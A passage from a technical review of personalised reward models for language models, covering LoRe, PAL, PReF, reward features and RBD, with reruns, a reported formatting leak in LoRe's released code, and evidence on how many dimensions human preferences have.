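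Eldagla and colleagues also found no reliable gain from individual terms on Community Alignment, which has more varied answers, so similarity among candidate answers does not fully explain every weak result.

### Judgements without a menu of answers

Another way around the problem is to let people construct their own responses. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with property disputes. They gave 108 participants recruited in China the same 42 situations and asked them to divide 100 points among the two to four people or groups with a claim in each. In one, someone forges a sword from another person's iron. In another, a person cares for a lost dog for years before its original owner reappears. Participants could choose any division, so no language model limited the views they could express.

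In a case with two claimants, the points for one determine the points for the other, so the case contributes one independent number. A case with three claimants contributes two, and a case with four contributes three. The study had 30 cases with two claimants, 11 with three and one with four, for a total of 55 dimensions.

Xiao and colleagues ran PCA on the table of people by allocations. The first three components explained only 28.9% of the variance, and 18 were needed to reach 80%. If all 55 dimensions had equal variance, 44 would have been needed, so the judgements have some shared structure. But describing each person with two or three numbers would miss most of the variation, even within the single subject of ownership.

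The number of components, 18, depends on noise, sample size and the choice of cases as well as on stable differences in values. Each participant judged each case once, so the variance includes hesitation and careless movements of the slider, which add dimensions. On the other hand, PCA on only 108 people probably overstates the share of variance that the leading components explain. A study with 42 variations on the sword case would probably need fewer components, and one with a wider range of disputes might need more.

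The team collected five responses to the same task from each of 24 language-model configurations. In a separate PCA of those 120 responses, 14 components explained 80% of the variance. The models differed from people much more in the amount of variation than in the number of directions. Along the 18 human components, the models' total variance was 32.6% of the human variance. The difference between 14 and 18 components is also hard to interpret because the responses came from only 24 configurations, whose average responses can differ along at most 23 dimensions.

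The reduced variation could matter if developers used model answers as candidates in preference data. In the sword case, one group of participants clustered around 14 points for the maker and another around 70, while the models clustered at 70. When a separating couple disputed who owned a shared tent, one human group gave the original buyer about half and another gave the buyer everything, but the models gave the buyer 70 points. People choosing between two such model answers about the tent would have had little chance to show which group they belonged to.

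## A shared reward basis with a few weights for each person

When a data set such as PRISM records who made each choice, a researcher can fit a separate reward head for every person. But fitting a head with 4,096 weights takes far more choices than most people make. LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) is a compromise in which everyone shares a small reward basis and each person has a few user weights for combining its members. Bose and colleagues, from Meta and the University of Washington, released the method in April 2025 and also presented it as a poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

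In the original experiments, LoRe predicted choices better than one shared reward on all three data sets. The gain for real people is now in doubt. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code revealed the preferred answers on PRISM. In comparisons by two other teams, LoRe's scores ranged from 2.1 points below a shared reward to 1.8 points above it.

### From a table to a function

LoRe starts from the users-by-answers table of collaborative filtering. If this table, P, has rank B, it is the product of two smaller tables:

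P = W R

R contains the B shared rows, and W contains each person's B weights.

For a language model, R would need a column for every possible pair of prompt and answer. Bose and colleagues give vocabulary sizes of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and text lengths of 2,048 tokens or more. Even the smallest vocabulary and shortest length allow 32,000^2,048 different texts, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

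LoRe therefore replaces the stored table R with a function of the embedding:

R(x, y) = A e(x, y)

A is a table with B rows and one column for each embedding entry, so each row of A is a reward head. The score that person i gives an answer is

r_i(x, y) = w_i · A e(x, y)

where w_i is the list of that person's B weights. Because the scores come from a function, LoRe can score an answer that nobody has ever rated.

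The paper also describes two more flexible versions, one that replaces A with a small neural network and another that also adjusts the earlier layers of the language model. All the published results come from the linear version, which uses frozen embeddings of 4,096 entries from Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model.

### Weights that sum to one

LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so they lie on a simplex. Each person's score for an answer is then a weighted average of the scores from the B shared heads. If every head scores one answer above another, LoRe predicts that everyone will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

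Each person's weights sum to 1, so with B = 1 everyone's single weight is 1 and LoRe reduces to one shared reward. With B = 2, each person has one free weight, which determines the other. In general, with B heads, people can differ along at most B − 1 directions.

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben, Carla and David each had a different combination of weights, with 2 or −2 on detail and 2 or −2 on religious content. Suppose the basis contains three heads. Written as (weight on detail, weight on religious content), head 1 is (6, −2), head 2 is (−6, −2) and head 3 is (0, 4).

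| Person | Share of head 1 | Share of head 2 | Share of head 3 | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | (2, 2) |
| Ben | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | (2, −2) |
| Carla | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | (−2, 2) |
| David | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | (−2, −2) |

Reproducing all four people's preferences exactly takes three heads, because every weighted average of two heads lies on the line between them, and the four people do not lie on one line. If weights could be negative, two heads would be enough, one for detail and one for religious content. A LoRe basis can therefore have more heads than there are directions along which people differ.

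The three heads in this example are the corners of a triangle that contains all four people, and any larger triangle around them would fit equally well. The heads do not correspond to actual people or to single qualities. Nobody in the group has weights of 6 and −2, and "detail" would be an incomplete label for head 1, which also penalizes religious content.

### Fitting the basis and adding a new person

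LoRe learns the basis and the weights together from people's recorded choices. For a difference vector d (chosen minus rejected), w_i · A d is the lead that person i's reward gives the chosen answer. The method minimises

Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_d −log σ(w_i · A d)

where σ is the logistic function and n_i is the number of comparisons from person i. Dividing by n_i gives everyone equal influence, whether they made four comparisons or 400.

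For a new person, LoRe freezes A and fits only that person's weights to a few of their choices. This is much easier than fitting A and the weights together, because the loss is convex in the weights when A is fixed, so any local minimum is the best solution overall. The joint fit multiplies two unknowns, so it can reach different solutions from different starting points.

Even a few weights can overfit. Suppose a new person has made one comparison and the basis has eight heads. Seven heads score the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and the eighth scores it 1.1 points above. The predicted gap for this person is a weighted average of these gaps, so it is largest when the eighth head has all the weight. The whole profile would then depend on a single choice that all eight heads predicted correctly. More comparisons make such extreme fits less likely, but the published formula for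 new people has no term that pulls their weights towards those of a typical person. Stopping the fit early could have a similar effect.

A small basis could also help a developer generate answers. Earlier research shows how to train one language model for each of several rewards and combine the models for any set of weights. With eight shared rewards, a developer would need eight models instead of one per person. Bose and colleagues also derive a version that learns the language models directly from choices, without a separate reward model. Their experiments measure only how well LoRe predicts choices, because the people whose choices were recorded are not available to judge new answers.

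### How many numbers LoRe saves

With N people and B heads, LoRe has B × 4,096 numbers in the basis and B × N user weights. For 1,000 people and eight heads, that is 32,768 plus 8,000, or about 41,000 numbers. A separate head for each person would take 4.1 million, about 100 times as many. Each additional person adds eight weights, seven of which are free.

The paper compares this with two other personalised methods, PAL and variational preference learning (VPL). VPL uses a neural network to turn a person's past choices into a description of their preferences. The paper's formulas give about 2.36 million parameters for VPL and 2.40 million for PAL, for the same 1,000 people and eight prototypes. LoRe's parameter count grows with the number of people and VPL's does not, so LoRe with eight heads would have more parameters than VPL once there were about 291,000 people.

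These savings follow from the choice of B, and eight heads can be fitted to any table of preferences, even if the fit is poor. Whether eight are enough depends on how well they predict choices.

### The published experiments

Bose and colleagues divided the people in each data set into two equal groups. They fitted the basis to the first group's choices and used the second group to test how well LoRe adapts to new people. The accuracies below are for comparisons not used for fitting, averaged over both groups and 20 random splits. The shared reward is one linear head on the same embeddings.

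| Data set | People in each group | Examples per person, first group / new people | Shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000, simulated | 45 / 9 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 1,000, simulated | 45 / 9 | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 1,000, simulated | 45 / 9 | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 | 100 / 50 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
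| Reddit TLDR | 20 | 150 / 50 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 643 | 3.84 / 3.87 on average | 62.5% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts with eight answers each, and ten existing reward models have scored every answer. To simulate a user, Bose and colleagues drew ten random non-negative weights that sum to one. The user's score for an answer is the weighted average of the ten models' scores. The simulated user prefers the answer with the highest score to the one with the lowest.

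The table of scores therefore cannot have a rank above ten, so low rank is built into this data set. The simulated users' weights obey the same constraint as LoRe's, and the users never make mistakes or face a close decision. The experiment is evidence that LoRe can recover such a structure where it exists, and that linear functions of the embeddings approximate the ten reward models well. It does not test whether human preferences have this structure.

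The diversity labels are also relative. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares, with a parameter of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The sum of a user's squared weights is 1 for a user who follows a single reward model and 0.1 for one who weights all ten equally. Its expected value is 0.99 in the very diverse setting and still 0.55 in the "near uniform" one. In the very diverse setting, adapting to a new user mostly means working out which of the ten reward models the user follows, and nine error-free choices provide much of the information needed to do that.

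In Reddit TLDR, real people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues removed workers with fewer than 50 annotations, which left 40 people with about 4,000 labelled pairs each. LoRe led the shared reward by 5.6 points with 100 examples per person in the first group and by 2.8 points with 150. The extra examples raised the shared reward's score by 3.7 points and LoRe's by 0.9, so the lead might shrink further with more data.

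Bose and colleagues chose the number of heads, B, from values between 2 and 50 by testing on held-out data, but they did not report the chosen values. The TLDR basis was fitted to only 20 people. With 20 heads, each person could have their own, and the basis would not need to capture anything they share. Without the value of B, the TLDR result is evidence for personalisation but not for a small number of dimensions.

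LoRe's largest gain for new people was on PRISM, the data set with the least information about each of them. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 71.0%, with fewer than four examples per person. On TLDR, the gain was 2.4 points when each new person supplied 50 examples and each person in the first group supplied 150. For the very diverse simulated users, it was 6.9 points. The real people in PRISM thus appeared easier to learn from than artificial users designed to fit the method.

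### A formatting clue in the released code

Eldagla and colleagues reran the LoRe team's released code and found two faults. The first is that, when preparing text for the embedding model, the code stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a Python list. If the rejected answer was "Hello there", the embedding model received ['Hello there']. A reward model could therefore identify the preferred answer from the formatting alone, without learning anything about what people like. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pairs had the same formatting difference.

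The team reformatted both answers in the same way. They also removed the 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected answer. The old code had turned each missing answer into an empty pair of brackets. Held-out accuracy in their reproduction fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model without further fitting.

The fault also made every member of the reward basis converge on the same direction, which separates bracketed text from plain text. Someone who examined only the basis could have concluded that one dimension explains everybody's preferences. After the repair, the members no longer converged on one direction.

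The second fault is in how the released code finds the pretrained reward direction. The code can penalize a basis for moving away from this direction, but it loads the pretrained model without its scoring head and uses one column of the last remaining linear layer as the reward direction. That column belongs to an internal step of the network and does not score answers. Eldagla and colleagues loaded the real scoring head and ran LoRe with the penalty switched off, as in the paper's formula.

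The 0.98 comes from their reproduction; the published PRISM figure is 71.0%. The difference is hard to explain. One direction is enough to detect brackets, so a clue in every pair should have helped the shared reward as much as LoRe. Both should then have scored far above the published 71.0% and 62.5%. The published experiments may have used a different version of the code, or the fault may have affected only part of the data.

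Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates the preprocessing fault affected the published accuracies. They neither quote the correspondence nor cite a public correction, so the size of the error in the 71.0% figure is unknown.

They also do not say whether the fault affects TLDR or PersonalLLM. They identify PRISM as affected, since they had to recompute its embeddings. The code may have used a list because a PRISM participant can reject up to three answers to one message. If that guess is right, TLDR may not have the same problem, because each of its comparisons has only one rejected summary.

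### Two independent reruns

Two other papers have compared LoRe with a shared reward on the same data sets. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) stayed close to the original design, using Skywork-Reward embeddings, 1,287 PRISM participants, 40 TLDR workers and 20 random splits. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) trained a whole language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of a linear map on frozen embeddings, and averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the accuracy of the shared reward and then that of LoRe.

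| Data set | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee, Kweon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 62.5 → 71.0 | 64.4 → 63.0 | 60.1 → 60.0 |
| TLDR, 100 examples | 60.0 → 65.6 | 67.8 → 68.3 | 59.5 → 61.3 |
| TLDR, 150 examples | 63.7 → 66.5 | 68.1 → 68.6 | 60.9 → 61.7 |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 86.4 → 93.8 | not tested | 90.4 → 89.0 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 87.5 → 94.1 | not tested | 91.1 → 89.2 |
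| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 93.2 → 96.0 | not tested | 94.7 → 92.6 |

The gain on PRISM disappears in both reruns. Neither team reports an accuracy near 98%, so their PRISM data probably did not contain the formatting clue. On TLDR, LoRe keeps a lead of 0.5 to 1.8 points. With 150 examples, its lead is smaller than the standard deviation of its accuracy between runs in Cai and colleagues' rerun (0.5 points against 1.0), and only slightly larger in Lee, Kweon and colleagues' rerun (0.8 points against 0.6).

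Both teams developed rival methods, so they had less reason to tune LoRe than their own models. But they also had less reason to tune the shared reward, which did as well as LoRe or better on PRISM under the same conditions.

The shared reward explains much of the change on TLDR. With 100 examples per person, it scored 60.0% in the original paper and 67.8% in the rerun by Cai and colleagues. That 7.8-point difference is larger than LoRe's original lead of 5.6 points. Twenty people with 100 examples each supply only 2,000 comparisons for a head with 4,096 weights, so small changes in settings such as the learning rate and the stopping point can have a large effect on the trained head.

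The pretrained reward model also scored higher on TLDR in the rerun (62.6%) than in the original paper (56.8%), although both teams used Skywork-Reward. A wrong reward direction like the one in the released code could explain the gap, or the two teams could have formatted the posts and summaries differently.

### Why LoRe can fail where the structure exists

In the PersonalLLM rerun, LoRe scored below the shared reward in all three settings, even though the simulated users do differ in a low-rank way. Lee, Kweon and colleagues' own method also combines shared rewards with personal weights, and it reached 95.3% in the very diverse setting, compared with 90.4% for the shared reward. So the differences between users could be learned, but LoRe did not make good use of them with this language model. Likewise, LoRe's failure to improve on a shared reward in PRISM does not show that the participants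 want the same things.

Both teams blame the way LoRe estimates user weights, which is to fit each new person separately, without any starting assumption about what people usually want. Lee, Kweon and colleagues instead train a network that estimates both the weights and their uncertainty from a person's choices. It estimates a person's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe and two other methods that fit weights step by step.

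Cai and colleagues keep the step-by-step fitting but learn a common starting point. They choose it so that one small adjustment, based on a few of a person's choices, improves predictions of that person's other choices. The weights for someone who has made only a few choices therefore stay close to the typical weights. When they instead trained each person's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM for people in the first group fell from 64.8% to 63.1%, about the same as LoRe's 63.0%.

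Even the improved methods gain little on data from real people. With the first version of the Skywork embeddings, Cai and colleagues' method beats the shared reward by 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.2 points on TLDR with 150 examples. Lee, Kweon and colleagues report gains of 1.7 and 2.0 points, compared with 4.9 points in the very diverse simulation.

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of shared rewards. Going from one to two improved accuracy slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. With two shared rewards, people's rankings can differ only through the signs and ratio of their two weights, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change which answer scores higher.

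This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that a very small basis is enough. However, the result could mean either that people differ mainly along one direction or that the data are too sparse to reveal any others. PRISM participants in this experiment had about six conversations each, and the team used only half of them for fitting. With about three conversations per person, a third or fourth shared reward could describe a real difference between people and still fail to improve predictions.

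## Other factorised reward models, and tests with live users

PAL, PReF and the reward-feature model, like LoRe, combine shared scores with a few weights for each person, but they limit the number of dimensions in different ways. In a test of PReF, volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67% of the time.

None of the three papers shows that real people's preferences over text have few dimensions. Most of their experiments use simulated users, whose tastes the researchers built from a short list of qualities. PAL's test on real choices between images needed no personal dimension, and the volunteer study does not separate personal tastes from shared ones.

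### Ideal points mixed from a few prototypes

A reward head with a positive weight on length always gives a higher score to the longer of two otherwise equal answers. In the ideal point model, which Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. The model can therefore represent someone who prefers a medium length, such as 300 words, to both 100 and 500 words. No single weight on length can reproduce both preferences.

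In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) build a reward model for text and images on this idea. A neural network maps each prompt and answer to a point. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, which are typical ideal points shared by everyone. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so people can differ along at most K − 1 directions. The team acknowledges that the model will not generalise to a new person whose ideal point lies outside the region the prototypes enclose.

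Despite the different geometry, PAL is close to a reward basis. With one quality x and an ideal point a, a person's score is

−(x − a)² = −x² + 2ax − a²

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. The first term is the same for everyone, so only 2ax, a personal weight multiplied by x, differs between people. The same holds for many qualities if the network's map is linear. PAL then consists of one shared, curved score plus personal weights on a few directions.

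In a second version of PAL, the target also depends on the prompt, so the model can represent a person who wants brief answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for stories. The number of personal weights stays the same.

For text, the team used a version of Reddit TLDR in which people choose summaries by length. A majority group prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. People therefore differ along one direction by construction, and a model with two prototypes has exactly one direction along which people can vary. With ten choices from each new person, the larger PAL model predicted 91.6% of new people's choices, compared with 92.8% for people in the training data. The abstract reports a 36% improvement for new people over the previous best method, P-DPO. P-DPO treats all new people alike and scored about 55%, so this gain mostly measures the benefit of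 adapting to individuals at all.

The Pick-a-Pic data set records real people's choices between two generated images. On test pairs that did not overlap with earlier training data, PAL reached 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for the previous best model. However, Chen, Chen and colleagues note that PAL beats earlier models even with K = 1, when everyone has the same ideal point, so the improvement cannot come from personalisation. They suspect that the recorded preferences are too uniform because annotators had strict instructions and a few people supplied much of the data.

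To create disagreement, the researchers tinted some of the images and invented one group that prefers red tones and another that prefers blue. In the version with the most tinted images, PAL scored 95.2% and a model without groups scored 75.4%. This is evidence that PAL can learn a single dimension of preference that researchers have added, but not that people's real tastes in images vary along only one dimension.

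### A singular value decomposition and well-chosen questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which models a person's score for an answer as a weighted sum of J base scores. A small language model computes the base scores from the prompt and the answer. Unlike in LoRe and PAL, the weights can be negative, so one base score for formality can serve both people who like formal answers and people who dislike them.

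The result of such a joint fit depends on its starting point, so PReF begins with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses a table as a sum of rank-one tables, ordered from largest to smallest.

1. Arrange the choices in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the user prefers the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second.
2. Apply SVD and keep the J largest parts. This gives each user J starting weights and each pair J starting scores.
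3. Train the language model to reproduce the pairs' starting scores from the text.
4. Adjust the model and the user weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

PCA is the same decomposition after subtracting the column means. PReF's published algorithm does not subtract them, so at least one of its J dimensions probably represents preferences the users share.

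For a new user, PReF fits only the J weights, as LoRe does, but it chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about them. Let φ be the list of differences in base scores between two answers. The next pair should have the largest value of

φᵀ H⁻¹ φ, where H = Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability of choosing the first answer, β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Suppose five earlier pairs differed by one unit in detail and not at all in humour, with p close to one half each time. With β = 0.25, the entry of H is 1.5 for detail and 0.25 for humour. A pair that differs by one unit in humour then has six times the uncertainty of one that differs by one unit in detail, so PReF selects the humour pair. In a simulated test, 15 questions chosen this way performed as well as more than 40 random ones.

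### Simulated users with a short list of traits

The team's first data set, Attributes, has 84 users, all simulated by GPT-4o. The researchers defined seven qualities, including length, formality, humour and confidence, and gave each user preferences on two of them. One user might like concise and formal answers, another verbose and humorous ones. PReF used eight base scores for this data set, one more than the number of qualities.

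The second data set uses prompts and user profiles from PRISM, but GPT-4o simulated the participants' choices from their profiles, which include age, religion, stated values and preferred style. The simulation was needed because the method requires several users per pair, and PRISM participants hardly ever judged the same pair. Each pair consisted of an original answer and a version that another model had rewritten for a randomly chosen participant. With 50 simulated users per pair, the data set has about 110,000 choices, or 3% of the full table of users and pairs.

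With 40 choices per user, accuracy on these data improved as the team added base scores, but only slightly beyond six. The singular values also levelled off at about that point. This does test whether the preferences are low-rank, but the users were impersonated by GPT-4o. A model working from short profiles may make similar choices for everyone with a similar profile, which would lower the number of dimensions. More base scores might also have helped if there had been more than 40 choices per user.

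After only five answers from a new user, PReF predicted the simulated choices better than a shared reward did. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well. On the PRISM profiles, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. Responses that followed the participant's own written instructions to a chatbot won 61.9% of the time. A language model judged this comparison, and language-model choices had also trained the base scores, so PReF may have learned the judge's preferences better than the participants'.

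### The test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether base scores learned from the simulated Attributes users would work for real people. They recruited 28 volunteers, although a histogram in the appendix shows only 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT focused on science and technology.

Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers to each and chose the better answer or neither. PReF picked the first 15 prompts to estimate the volunteer's weights. The other 15 were chosen at random and served as the test. The volunteers did not know about this division. In the test, one answer came from GPT-4o without personalisation. To produce the other, GPT-4o revised that answer many times, with different combinations of traits, and PReF selected the version that best fitted the volunteer's weights. Both answers were limited to a short paragraph.

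The personalised answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. With 420 independent comparisons, the margin would be about 4.5 points either way instead of 9.6, so the interval probably accounts for differences between volunteers. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The team suggests that its short list of traits contained none it could use to improve answers for the indifferent volunteers.

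The study's main weakness is its comparison with GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Volunteers never saw answers revised for the average person, for someone else or with random traits. If most of them liked, say, concise and confident answers, then one revision for everybody could have won about as often. The personalised answers were also second drafts, chosen from a large pool, while GPT-4o's ordinary answers were first drafts. The result is evidence that the whole procedure improved answers for this group, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning individual tastes.

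The study also did not vary the number of base scores. It rests on the assumption that a few dimensions learned from simulated users are enough to be useful, and the 67% figure gives this some support. People could still differ in many ways that the base scores do not capture.

### Thirteen planted qualities and 32 learned features

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use the same weighted sum as PReF with a simpler training procedure. They replace the last layer of a Gemma model with d outputs, called reward features, and learn the features and the raters' weights together. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit d weights by logistic regression.

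They trained the model on about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, using simulated raters to choose between the answers in each pair. They defined 13 measures that a program can compute, such as the length of an answer, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater likes or dislikes each measure, which gives 8,192 possible raters, and always chooses the answer with the higher total. They tested the model on 500 raters who were not in the training data.

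The raters' preferences had 13 dimensions, but the model needed at least 32 learned features to keep almost all of its accuracy as the raters became more diverse. The model was not given the measures and had to approximate them from text, and learned features can overlap or capture only part of a measure. A model can therefore need more features than people's preferences have dimensions.

After ten choices from a new rater, the model with 32 features predicted about 70% of the rater's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary shared reward model to the ten choices did not improve its predictions. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters do not capture how raters differ. But the number of weights could explain the failure equally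 well, because an embedding from a Gemma model of this size has 2,048 entries, and ten choices are far too few to fit that many weights. The PCA heads of Luo and colleagues, which also come from embeddings trained without user identities, adapted to several qualities from five examples.

In a further experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. They held out one model at a time and adapted to it with 50 choices. Reward features matched or beat the shared reward in most cases. However, they had removed every pair on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, which increases the possible benefit of personalisation. As in LoRe's tests on PersonalLLM, the small number of reward models also limits the rank of the data, here to at most seven for UltraFeedback and nine for PersonalLLM. Barreto and colleagues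 expect a larger advantage with real users, but the gains for PRISM participants in the LoRe reruns were small or absent, which gives this expectation little support.

The table compares the number of dimensions in each model with the structure of the data.

| Method and data | Dimensions in the model | Source of the choices | Structure built into the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, Reddit TLDR | 2 prototypes | Labels based on length | One direction, longer or shorter |
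| PAL, Pick-a-Pic | 1 prototype is enough | Real people | None |
| PReF, Attributes | 8 base scores | GPT-4o as 84 users | Seven qualities, two per user |
| PReF, PRISM profiles | 6 base scores | GPT-4o as PRISM participants | Written profiles |
| Reward features, UltraFeedback | 32 features | Simulated raters | 13 computed measures |

### Guarantees for models with few dimensions

Theorems about these models give the amount of data that a small number of dimensions saves. The PAL team proves one for the version with ideal points and a linear map. Suppose that embeddings have D entries, that N people supply the training data, and that a new person then makes m choices. The loss lies between 0 and 1. With high probability, the expected loss for new people exceeds that of the best possible model with K prototypes by at most about

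√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the shared map and the prototypes, and it shrinks as more people join the training data. The second is the cost of locating the new person. It depends on K but not on D, which is why a few choices can be enough even if the embeddings have thousands of entries. Going from two prototypes to eight quadruples the number of choices needed to keep the second term the same.

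For embeddings with 768 entries, the D² in the first term is about 590,000. With fewer people than that, as in PRISM, the bound is above 1 even before constants are included, so it gives no information about a loss that cannot exceed 1. Such bounds often greatly overstate the loss, and in the team's simulations, PAL needed only about 40 choices from a new person to predict their preferences about as well as those of people in the training data. The theorem also assumes that answers are spread evenly over a sphere, whereas real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others.

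The theorem does not require human preferences to have low rank, because it compares PAL only with the best model that has K prototypes. If people differ along 50 directions and K is 2, the bound still holds, but even the best two-prototype model may predict poorly. The guarantee would be useful if preferences had low rank, but the theorem provides no evidence that they do.

Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound for adaptive reward models in general. More choices per rater reduce the error from variation within each rater's choices, but only more raters can reduce the error from differences between raters. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is smallest when each rater makes just one. However, a factorised model cannot be learned from one choice per rater. If weights can be negative, any feature on which the two answers differ can explain a rater's single choice, so there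 is no way to tell from the data which features matter.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when a system can learn personal preferences while it is in use. Kang measures regret, the difference between a user's scores for their best answer and for the answer the system ranks first, summed over all rounds. Total regret stays below a fixed limit if the users are diverse enough, meaning that their weights together cover every direction of the shared features that could change which answer is best. If they don't, worst-case regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for a broad class of learning methods. For example, if no user cares about humour, the system cannot learn from their choices how to score it.

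The condition is met if the users' weights vary in all J dimensions. A model with ten features whose users differ along only three would not meet this requirement, but it could still meet the condition. Kang assumes that every person's reward is an exact weighted sum of J shared features, and that each user's best answer has a higher reward than the second best by at least a fixed margin. Because his theorem assumes a limited number of dimensions, it cannot be used to test whether J is small. He checked the theorem in a simulation with ten users and ten features over 400,000 rounds. That is about 40,000 choices per user, compared with a median of 19 in PRISM.

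### Comparisons from 2026

Each team found that its own method did well. In the PReF paper's comparison on Attributes, PReF scored 83% after ten answers from a new user, VPL 80% and PAL 59%. The paper's text describes these figures as measuring how well each method predicts choices, but the table's caption calls them win rates.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues also retrained PAL and PReF when they reran LoRe. Like LoRe, both had lower overall accuracy than a single shared reward in all three settings on PersonalLLM. The simulated preferences are low-rank, so these results again suggest problems in estimating the weights. Kang also cites a 2025 paper by Rezk and colleagues as finding that unpersonalised models often match or beat personalised ones, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers.

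*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model applies a user's personal criteria. Each item has a question, a user profile, one answer that follows the user's criteria and one that violates them. However, because the pairs come from written criteria, the number of dimensions in them depends partly on how the benchmark's developers wrote those criteria.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests more directly whether personal weights matter. On a benchmark called XRec, each method selected one of 64 candidate texts for a user. The researchers then replaced each user's fitted weights or past examples with someone else's. For every trained method, including their own, the swap changed ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text that runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0008. The methods had therefore learned almost nothing personal that affected this score, though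 the score may miss differences that a reader would care about. The same swap in the PReF study, with each volunteer judging answers tuned to another volunteer, would show how much of the 67% win rate depends on individual tastes.

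## Separating what a population shares from what individuals add

Researchers can test how much a personalised model depends on individual differences by swapping one person's weights for another's. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), which Eldagla and colleagues developed from LoRe, offers a more direct test. It fits what everyone shares and what each person adds as separate terms, so researchers can delete the personal terms and see whether predictions get worse.

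Deleting the personal terms made no measurable difference on Community Alignment, and they did not help on PRISM either. The same method did find strong individual preferences that the team had planted in test data. The results therefore rule out large individual differences of the kind RBD can represent, but people may still differ in weaker or more complicated ways.

### A shared term and a personal deviation

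RBD gives an answer the following score for user u:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

The reward basis V is a matrix whose K columns are reward heads with 4,096 entries each. All users share the K weights in w̄, and δ_u holds user u's K deviations from them. The population direction is V w̄, and user u's direction is V(w̄ + δ_u). If every δ_u is zero, all users have the same reward.

Splitting preferences this way predates language models. In *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) modeled preferences as a common score plus personal deviations. They assumed that most annotators follow the common score and a few depart from it strongly. *From Social to Individuals* (2018) reports that such models predicted comparisons better than a single consensus ranking.

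Like PReF's weights, and unlike LoRe's, RBD's weights can be negative, so even a single column can represent opposite tastes.

The fit minimises

−(1/n) Σ log σ(d · V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop |V w̄|² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ_u |V δ_u|²

The first sum runs over all n pairs, so people with more pairs have more influence, whereas LoRe weights everyone equally. The other two terms penalize the length of the population direction and the average squared length of the N personal deviations.

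Without penalties, the split between shared and personal would be arbitrary, because adding the same numbers to w̄ and subtracting them from every δ_u changes no prediction. Minimising the two penalties over all such shifts gives

average of V δ_u = (λ_pop / λ_δ) V w̄

Eldagla and colleagues used λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10. With these values, the average deviation at the optimum is a thousandth of the population direction, so the shared term contains nearly everything that people have in common. They chose both values using validation data, and 10 was the largest λ_δ they tried at that stage. The personal terms may therefore have been of little use, although neighbouring settings differed in accuracy by only about 0.001.

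### Why single columns have no fixed meaning

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both give detail a weight of 2, but Ana gives religious content 2 and Ben gives it −2. Two different bases can describe these weights equally well. Each column and direction below lists detail first and religious content second.

| | Basis 1 | Basis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Column 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
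| Shared weights | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Ana's deviation | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Ben's deviation | (0, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Population direction | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Ana's direction | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
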